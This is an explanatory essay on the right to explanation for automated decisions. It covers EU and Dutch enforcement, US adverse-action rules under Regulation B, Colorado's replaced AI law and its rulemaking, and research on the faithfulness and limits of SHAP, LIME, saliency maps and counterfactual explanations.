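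State and colleagues invented a bank that decides on loans automatically. They trained its model, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on credit data from southern Germany. The model predicted a risk score, and the bank granted the loan if the score was below 0.5. They asked the participants to imagine being the bank's internal legal consultant and to assess the explanations the bank would send to an ordinary customer. They collected nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

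The participants saw the output of three methods:

- SHAP, an input attribution based on the Shapley calculation;
- DiCE, which lists several fictitious applicants who resemble the real one but get a different result;
- LORE, which states one rule that covers the actual decision and another that would lead to a different one.

DiCE would give our loan applicant something like the three counterfactuals from the first section. LORE might produce a rule that the lender refuses anyone with an income of at most 46, at most two years at the address and at least one missed payment. It might also produce a rule that the lender approves anyone with no missed payment, at least two years at the address and an income of at least 34. The applicant can use these rules to predict some decisions about other people, which a single counterfactual does not allow.

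The participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The results on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any method complies with the GDPR. The participants cared most about whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which is also the standard the Court later adopted.

The views of nine carefully selected experts don't show how most lawyers would assess these methods, let alone most judges. The experts were also playing the role of the bank's adviser, and nobody tested whether loan applicants could use the output. A later section covers larger experiments on how readers cope with such methods. But the participants worked on law and AI, so if they had trouble with the explanations, an ordinary customer probably would too. Companies should also be cautious about the Court's hint on counterfactuals, because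 even the two methods that produce them did not clearly satisfy the experts.

### Explaining the model or justifying the decision

Górski thinks that better technical methods would not solve the problem, because the law needs a different kind of answer. The argument rests on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge may reach a verdict through intuition, mood or bias, but people expect the judgment to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not which neurons fired. According to Górski, technical methods give customers the equivalent of a description of the neurons, because they show how the system reached its decision without justifying it.

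A bank should instead justify its refusal by setting out the facts of the case, the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and reasoning that the customer and a supervisor can follow. It can't merely point to the score, just as a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies formally comply while customers learn nothing they can use.

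The Court's judgment supports part of this. The judges, too, rejected formulas as explanations and wanted the customer to be able to argue back. They relied on guidelines by European data protection authorities, which Górski also uses. The guidelines recommend that companies say which categories of data they use and justify why they consider them pertinent. If CK learns that her address lowered her score, she will want to know what her address has to do with paying €10 a month, which no attribution or counterfactual explains.

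But the judgment also shows the problem with replacing explanation by justification. The company must explain what it actually applied, and a persuasive justification may have nothing to do with that. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model gave her a low score for her postcode, but its letter justifies the refusal by her low income. She proves that the lender got her income wrong and applies again, and the lender refuses her again because correcting her income doesn't change the score. The comparison with judges fails here because a court's judgment is based on its written reasons, while the credit decision is based on the score. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if its written reasons are bad, whatever the judge was thinking.

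CK's case was of this kind. The Vienna court objected that the "equal weighting" did not match the real assessment, and a more eloquent letter from D&B would have made the mismatch harder to notice. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, which adds to the worry, but admits that such models invent facts and wants to constrain them with logical rules. The judgment fits better with Fleisher's position that the reasons people are owed must be true of the decision in question. The lender would first have to establish which factors produced the refusal and then defend them. Górski is right that most technical explanations lack this defence, but it is worth little unless the lender has established the actual factors.

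### The new right in consumer credit

For loans, the EU has since added a more specific right. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a clear and comprehensible explanation of how a lender assessed their creditworthiness. In Górski's paraphrase, this includes the logic and risks of the automated processing of their data, and its significance and effects on the decision. (The AI Act's own right to an explanation, in Article 86, applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.)

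The directive covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank may argue that Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer considers every application and makes the final choice. The new right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so the bank has to explain the score even if the officer made the decision. The directive would probably not help CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

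The directive also gives consumers a standard for judging the explanation, because Article 18(3) requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. An applicant who learns that her sex or date of birth lowered her score can therefore object that the lender should not have used it. This partly addresses Górski's concern, since the lender must be able to justify the factors it used as well as name them.

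Member states have to put a directive into national law. In the Netherlands, the finance minister drafted a decree amending the rules for financial companies, and in January 2026 he asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to review it. The authority's *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026) followed on 21 April, seven months before the new rules were due to apply.

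### Enforcement and the Uber fine

Courts have begun to apply the judgment. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court relied on it in May 2025 when giving a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. This is the largest penalty for automated decisions so far, though it was mostly about issues other than the right to an explanation. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to a permanent block. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while blocked. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

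*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, lists two violations. Uber broke the ban on fully automated decisions in Article 22, and it gave drivers too little information under Article 13, which governs what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, described the offence as deactivating accounts automatically without adequately informing the drivers, which makes it sound like a case about explanation. The French authority, the CNIL, emphasised the complete absence of human intervention in *Automated decisions* (2026).

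So explanation was a secondary issue. Even if Uber had fully explained its reasons to every blocked driver, it would still have violated Article 22, because no human took part in the decision. The information it failed to give was the general kind that a company owes people beforehand, whereas CK had asked about a decision that had already gone against her. The Dutch authority had imposed a smaller fine of €10 million on Uber in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. Uber says its policies include human reviews. It has appealed against the 2026 fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

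The Dutch authority is more specific about explanation in its April 2026 draft guidance, which it planned to finalise later that year. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), companies should always give a general explanation without being asked, usually before they decide. On request, they should also give a personal explanation that includes the data they used, the weight of each factor in that decision, and intermediate results such as scores. The authority recommends starting with a short overview that people can click for more detail. Following an Amsterdam court, it also advises against words like "may" and "possibly", which let a company describe what it might have done instead of what it did.

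The draft is stricter about black boxes than the Court had to be. PPC Land reports that, in the authority's view, no technique yet seems to explain the most opaque models well enough for automated decisions. A language model's explanation of itself doesn't count either, since the model can't assess its own parameters or training. Before deploying an opaque model, a company must therefore determine whether it will be able to explain the decisions. If it won't, the draft does not offer logs or audits as an alternative. The company can choose a simpler model or have employees make the decisions, provided that they do more than approve whatever the system recommends. For a lender, even having employees decide no longer removes the duty to explain, because Article 18(8) applies to scores that a loan officer merely takes into account.

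## Reasons for adverse decisions in United States law

American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. The Act bans discrimination in credit. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals, and it wanted applicants to be able to improve their credit or point out a mistake. The duty has no exception for opaque models. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required reasons for automated decisions in many other fields. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that relies mainly on disclosure, human review and records.

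### From a score to a list of reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through a set of rules called Regulation B. A lender that refuses a loan, closes an account or worsens its terms must state the "principal reason(s)". The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, collects the details:

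- The lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.
- The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. It may not tick the closest item on a sample form if that item played no part.
- It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must name a factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, such as the age of a car.
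- It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. The lender can report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

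The loan applicant from the first section scored 600 after gaining 120 points for income and 20 for time at the address, and losing 40 for a missed payment. Suppose people who just reach 620 average 105 points for income, 35 for time at the address and minus 20 for missed payments. Compared with them, the applicant is 15 points ahead on income, 15 behind on time at the address and 20 behind on missed payments, so the lender's letter would give the missed payment and the short time at the address as reasons. If the lender instead uses the averages for all applicants, and these are 135, 50 and 0, the applicant is behind on all three, and the lender could add income as a third reason. Regulation B allows the lender to send either letter.

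A learned model doesn't assign fixed points to each input, so lenders often estimate each input's contribution to the result with an attribution method such as SHAP. They combine related inputs and turn those that counted most against the applicant into phrases like "too many recent applications for credit".

An applicant learns little from such a letter. Ours could check whether the missed payment happened, but wouldn't know whether it lowered the score by 20 points or 200, or whether a clean record would have been enough. The European judges wanted CK to understand enough to contest her score. Regulation B doesn't require applicants to understand as much, but it is very strict about the reasons being true, so the readable but false letter about credit cards would violate it.

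### A lender that cannot identify its reasons

The CFPB wrote the circular to clarify that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to identify them. A lender can't defend itself by citing its "lack of understanding of its own methods", and it may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

On this reading, a lender may use a model only if it can explain its refusals. A lender could log every decision, invite outside auditors and publish its error rates, roughly as the European expert group suggested for black boxes, and still violate the Act if it couldn't say why it had refused somebody.

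The CFPB did not ban post-hoc methods, but it noted that they only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. Lenders must therefore check that the explanation is faithful to the model, which is hard because they would not need an approximation if they could read the true reasons directly from the model. Some checks are easy, though. If the letter lists a missed payment as a reason, the lender can delete the missed payment, run the model again and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the reason is probably wrong, but even if it does, the missed payment may still not be a principal reason, because inputs interact.

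The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. A circular only sets out how the agency reads the law. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary all stayed in place, so lenders must still give specific reasons, and these must be the factors they actually used. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit statement that a model's complexity is no excuse for not giving such reasons. A lender could now try to persuade a court that it gave the best reasons its model allowed, but the wording of Regulation B offers little support for that argument. Applicants can also sue under the Act, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the regulator.

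The CFPB has amended Regulation B since then, in ways that matter more for audits than for explanations. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none of them concerns the statement of reasons. The CFPB narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It also removed liability for disparate impact, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), a critical account by consumer advocates, explains as liability for practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. (A second rule, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), deals with small-business lending.)

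An auditor might find that a lender's model refuses women far more often than men, although it doesn't use sex as an input. Under the CFPB's new reading, this disparity alone no longer violates the Act. The refusal letters can't replace this lost protection, because each woman sees only her own letter and can't detect the disparity from it.

### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

A lender that must know its reasons could use an interpretable model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and could replace it. An explanation that doesn't always match the model gives some people false reasons.

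Rudin thinks black boxes often lack the large advantage in accuracy that would justify this drawback. For many datasets, many different models predict about equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Finding a simple one takes expertise and a lot of computation. Companies also have little reason to look for it, since it is hard to charge for a very short formula.

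Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the proprietary software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time.

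These comparisons reflect badly on COMPAS, but they show only that a simple rule can predict arrests as well as a complex product when neither predicts them well. Perhaps nobody can do much better from such data.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO published data on applications for loans secured on people's homes and challenged researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The model groups related inputs into small scores that a person can inspect separately, then combines the scores. The team reported that it was as accurate as neural networks, but FICO had made the task easier by first condensing the raw credit files into a couple of dozen meaningful variables.

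A newer study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data like this. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets. Additive models are like the loan score, except that each input can have a curve instead of a fixed number of points. The datasets came from many fields, so the result doesn't show whether the same would hold for a particular bank's loans.

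Simple models do lose accuracy on other tasks, such as recognising images or speech, where a single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing by itself. No formula short enough to read comes close to a deep network on these tasks. Rudin limits the claim about simple models to data with meaningful variables. Rudin's group has built image-classifying networks that show similar training images as the grounds for a classification, but these are still far more complicated than a list of rules.

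Opaque models may offer more in lending than the FICO result suggests. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictably Unequal?* that a random forest predicted defaults on American mortgages better than a traditional statistical model, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch. The traditional model was fairly basic, though, and a better readable model might have closed some of the accuracy gap. Even a gap that looks trivial in a benchmark can matter to a bank. If a bank makes 100,000 loans, lowering the default rate from 4% to 3.9% avoids 100 defaults.

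*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if good predictions require complexity and the lender's interests don't differ too much from society's. In its application to consumer lending, complex models did better than simple ones, provided that the regulator examined them with tools designed to find a specific problem, such as unequal treatment. This is a serious argument for accepting audits where explanation is difficult, although such audits help society as a whole more than they help a refused applicant.

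For ordinary credit decisions, Rudin's weaker policy proposal seems like the right place to start. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of the best readable alternative. This would show how much accuracy, if any, a lender would lose by using a readable model, and a lender that would lose none would have no excuse for using the black box. Neither Regulation B nor the European guidelines require this comparison.

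### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's 2024 Act would have extended something like the credit rule to jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. A company whose system was a substantial factor in a decision against somebody would have had to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed, what types of data it processed, and where the data came from.

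The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis complained of the Act's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and soon set up a working group to revise it. It also reports that industry strongly opposed the Act and that Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. According to the legislature's page for the replacement, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026. It passed its final votes by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The old Act was due to take effect on 30 June, but Morrison Foerster (2026) note that it now never will.

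The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result.

| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Statement of the principal reasons for the decision | Plain-language description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
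| Data used | Types and sources, as part of that statement | Types, categories and sources on request, as far as the developer has supplied them |
| Correction | Opportunity to correct wrong personal data | Instructions for obtaining and correcting wrong personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
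| Prevention | Risk management, impact assessments and reasonable care to avoid discrimination | None of these |
| Records | Impact assessments, for at least three years after the system's last use | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance, for at least three years |

The new statute drops the requirement to tell people the main reason for an adverse decision. If a landlord in Denver rejected an applicant partly because of a low automated score, the 2024 Act would have required the landlord to tell her the main reason, such as an old eviction. Under the new statute alone, the landlord could write that her application had been refused and that an agent had considered a score from a certain company along with her references. She would learn how the landlord used the system, but not what in her file had counted against her.

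The legislature did keep a form of explanation, but for the human reviewer instead of the applicant. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output", as well as the system's purpose, limitations and categories of inputs. The reviewer must also be trained, look at the primary evidence, have the power to overturn the decision and not simply defer to the system. This arrangement has some merit, because a reviewer who understands the score can correct a bad decision immediately, while an applicant can only complain about it. But the tenant must first decide whether to ask for a review and what evidence to bring, and knowing about the eviction would help her do both. The landlord can also refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. If nobody can identify the principal factors behind its score, the landlord can't offer a review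 that meets the definition, yet the statute does not clearly forbid it to use the score.

The right to correct data is the most useful of the new rights when the file is wrong. If the eviction was another person's, the tenant can have the entry removed, but she must first obtain her data and notice the error. She can't demand a correction to the score itself.

The legislature lists version numbers, changelogs and documentation of changes as examples of records companies might keep, but it doesn't expressly require them to store the inputs and output of each decision. A landlord might therefore be able to prove which version of the software it used in March but not what the software returned for this tenant, which falls short of traceability. The law also doesn't require anyone to audit the system, and it no longer includes the impact assessments, which were the closest thing to an audit in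 the old Act.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

Loan applicants in Colorado are still entitled to specific reasons for a rejection, because federal law still applies to lenders. A lender can use its federal notice to meet the state's requirements too, if the notice contains everything state law requires. So a person rejected by both a bank and a landlord may get specific reasons from the bank but none from the landlord.

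### The attorney general's rules and the xAI lawsuit

The legislature left the details of the new disclosures to the attorney general, Phil Weiser, and said that consumers should receive "meaningful and understandable information". Weiser's department used this to restore the requirement to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft of 11 August, would require companies to describe the principal reasons "with specificity". As under Regulation B, a reference to internal standards or policies would not be enough. If a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord demands a larger deposit and tells the tenant that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on her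 rental history and credit score.

The draft also requires notices to be accurate and to suit the people who receive them, so it treats giving reasons, making them understandable and making them true as separate requirements, much as NIST's principles do. Its examples are less rigorous, since a company could meet the specificity requirement by telling someone that the outcome was based on their "health condition information", without naming the condition.

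If the final rules keep this requirement, Colorado law will again be close to American credit law. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that they could not use a hiring tool in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons behind an individual output.

It is debatable whether Weiser may do this. His department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) presents the draft as a clarification of the statute. But the legislature had just replaced a law that required principal reasons with one that, for consumers, doesn't mention them, and a court might find that the attorney general can't restore the requirement by rule. On the other hand, it is hard to see how information about a refusal can be meaningful if it leaves out why the company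 refused.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed some revisions but objected that several provisions still went beyond the statute. Crenshaw asked for a cost estimate and at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. At the hearing, consumer groups including EPIC, which campaigns for privacy, asked for stronger rules. Weiser must adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to apply from 1 January.

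xAI's lawsuit may leave the law without force for some time after that. In the spring the company and the attorney general jointly asked the federal court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed. As Davis Wright Tremaine quote the order, it also covers any law that replaces the 2024 Act. Weiser may not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still on hold. If the court ruled in March 2027, Weiser could take no action against a landlord who had rejected a tenant in January without any notice at all, and the new law gives the tenant no right to sue.

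## Experiments on explanation methods and their readers

American credit law requires a refusal letter to give the real reasons for the refusal, and the EU's highest court requires an explanation that lets the customer contest the decision. A lender with a complex model often relies on a post-hoc method such as SHAP or LIME to meet both requirements. Researchers have tested whether these methods identify the inputs that drove an output, and whether people who read the results understand the model better. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

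### How SHAP divides up an output

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains from a joint project among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the same division to a model's inputs. The share of an input j is:

share of j = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

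Here n is the number of inputs. S runs through every group of inputs that leaves out j, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have a reference person's values. The last bracket is the change in the output when j switches from the reference person's value to the applicant's.

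The factorials are only weights. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes the inputs as joining one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change that occurs when it joins, and its share is the average credit over all possible orders. With two inputs there are two orders, and each counts for half.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and it refuses only if income is low and debt is high. An applicant has both traits, and the reference person has neither. If we switch income first, the output stays at 0, because a low income alone doesn't lead to a refusal. Switching debt then raises it to 1, so debt gets all the credit. In the opposite order, income gets all of it. The averages are:

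income = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

debt = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

If the reference person instead has high debt but earns well, switching debt changes nothing, because the applicant's debt is equally high. Switching income changes the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so income gets 1 and debt gets 0.

| Reference | Share of low income | Share of high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High debt, good income | 1 | 0 |
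| Low income, little debt | 0 | 1 |
| Ten people: six with neither trait, three with only high debt, one with only a low income | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last row is the average over the ten people. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that a calculation with many reference people always reduces to such an average. Every row is correct. The European expert group called a system a black box if nobody can say which combination of inputs contributed to an output, but there is no single answer until somebody chooses a comparison. By choosing a suitable one, the lender could tell this applicant that debt contributed nothing.

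Engineers often trust SHAP because Shapley's division is the only one with certain attractive properties. For example, the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output, and an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero. But the division is unique only once the engineer has chosen what to compare the applicant with. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that this choice heavily influences the shares, that the criteria for making it can be unclear, and that a neutral reference may not exist. American credit law handles this fairly well, because the official commentary on Regulation B at least names two averages a lender may use.

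Even with a fixed reference, the shares can hide how the inputs combine. Suppose a harsher model refuses anyone with a low income or high debt. Compared with someone who has neither trait, the applicant again gets 0.5 for income and 0.5 for debt. If the lender refuses only people with both traits, the applicant can get the loan by paying off the debt. Under the harsher model, they would also have to earn more. The shares are the same in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from them whether paying off the debt is enough.

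### Sanity checks on highlighted images

Many attribution methods explain image classifiers by producing saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. If a network recognised a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that don't depend on whether a map looks right.

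One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting near the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change. The other test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

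Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after the weights in many layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative pixels was no longer related to the original.

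If a saliency map stays the same whatever the network has learned, it can't show that the network has learned something wrong. A doctor who sees a tumour outlined on the map might conclude that the network relied on the tumour, even though the method would also have outlined it for a network with random weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed. It used pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks to recognise only one of them. Guided BackProp passed on these pictures because its maps highlighted the object that determined the answer. Its earlier failure may owe as much to the test pictures as to the method. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but the map may still be wrong.

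### When methods disagree

Lenders mostly use tabular data rather than images. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies who used SHAP, LIME and similar methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

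Krishna and colleagues then ran six explanation methods on models for four datasets. On data about American defendants, which had seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked a neural network's inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on data about German loan applicants, which had twenty inputs, and most on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. But when LIME and SHAP scored whole segments of photographs, they had about 95% of the top segments in common.

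In a further study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They commonly preferred one because of the theory behind its method or the method's recent publication, because it matched their intuition, or because they considered LIME and SHAP the right tools for tabular data. Fourteen had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of the fourteen used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and only two suggested measuring a property such as faithfulness.

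Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The rows of the table above disagree too, and LIME describes small changes near the applicant while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference. The way people resolve the disagreement is more worrying, because a data scientist who picks the explanation that matches their intuition will miss the cases where the model does something unexpected, and explanations are most valuable in those cases. Disagreement also lets lenders choose which reasons to give, which they shouldn't be able to do. An American refusal letter normally contains up to four reasons, so a lender that tries six methods could pick the four reasons that embarrass it least.

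*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the choice of method matter less, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### Why the shares can't answer some questions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some common questions, the shares a method assigns to a model's inputs may be no more reliable than random guessing. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's effect.

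The problem appears even with a single input. Suppose a score depends only on income. An applicant who earns 40 thousand euros scores 600, and a reference person who earns 60 thousand scores 650. By completeness, the share attributed to income is 600 − 650 = −50. The score might rise steadily between these incomes, by 2.5 points per thousand euros, or it might fall to 580 at an income of 45 thousand and then climb to 650. The share is −50 in both cases, but a raise of five thousand euros would help the applicant in the first case and hurt them in the second.

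The theorem generalises this. Suppose somebody looks only at the shares and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the applicant, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. Call the chance of a correct answer that they can guarantee when the score rises the specificity, and the chance they can guarantee when it falls the sensitivity. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

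Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. However cleverly someone reads the shares, they can't guarantee a better result.

The theorem requires a model from a family flexible enough to bend where needed, as ordinary neural networks are, and some reference cases outside the range in question. It does not apply to simple additive scores like the one in the first section. The theorem concerns guarantees across every model in the family, so it does not show whether SHAP works well on the models people actually train.

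Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the values that explanation methods assign to an input could be used to tell if raising that input would increase the output, and if the output responded to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables, gradients and LIME could do better than SHAP, but on images no method was much use.

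Some researchers had already concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules for a clinical trial had no effect on its survival result. This doesn't follow, because an input with a Shapley value of zero can still change the output.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, a lender can raise the income in the application in small steps and look at the scores. This takes more computation but answers the question directly. The lender only has to keep the altered applications realistic, since a model may behave strangely on an impossible one, such as an application from a twenty-year-old who has lived at the same address for thirty years.

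### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Much of the newest work is about which conclusions an explanation supports. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular data and found that none was best in all conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many known failures to unstated choices, such as which reference to use. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving each explanation a card that states, in plain language and with mathematical backing, what the reader may and may not conclude from it. Companies can also make explanations look innocent, because SHAP and LIME can be manipulated to hide discrimination, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

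Customers who contest a refusal usually want to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods can't show that a refusal was wrong, even for customers whose common sense is correct.

Suppose an applicant who earns €40,000 is refused a loan and learns from a counterfactual explanation that an otherwise identical person earning €40,100 would get it. People this similar should get the same decision, so the lender has misjudged one of them. But perhaps it should have refused both, so the counterfactual doesn't prove that the applicant's own refusal was wrong.

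LIME proves even less. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which makes little sense. From this the applicant can infer at most that the model misestimates the risk for somebody similar, and that error may not change any decision. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same, has the same limits as a counterfactual. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender that learns of an error on a similar applicant has little reason to reverse its decision.

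Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reconsider:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that an entry is false, and the model approves the loan once the lender corrects it.
- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.
- **Conflicting models.** The lender trains a hundred models by the same procedure, changing only details such as the random starting point, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision the data really warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging this person.

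None of this evidence is an explanation of the output. Proving that data are wrong requires records and a chance to rerun the model. Someone at the university has to read the student's drafts, and only the lender or an auditor with access to the training data can train a hundred models. Traceability and auditability may therefore help an applicant prove a mistake more than the explanation they are supposed to replace.

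The result depends on defining "wrong" narrowly, to mean that the lender misjudged the applicant by its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside objections to the standards themselves. A counterfactual can still support such objections, as it did for the Finnish man who learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman.

### Feeling that one understands

A method can name the right inputs and still leave its readers none the wiser. Researchers measure understanding in several ways:

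- Participants predict the model's output on new cases.
- They look at outputs, some of them badly wrong, and try to notice the errors.
- They choose an action, such as the change that would get a refused applicant the loan. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), they had to pick the most accurate of three models.
- They report how well they think they understand.

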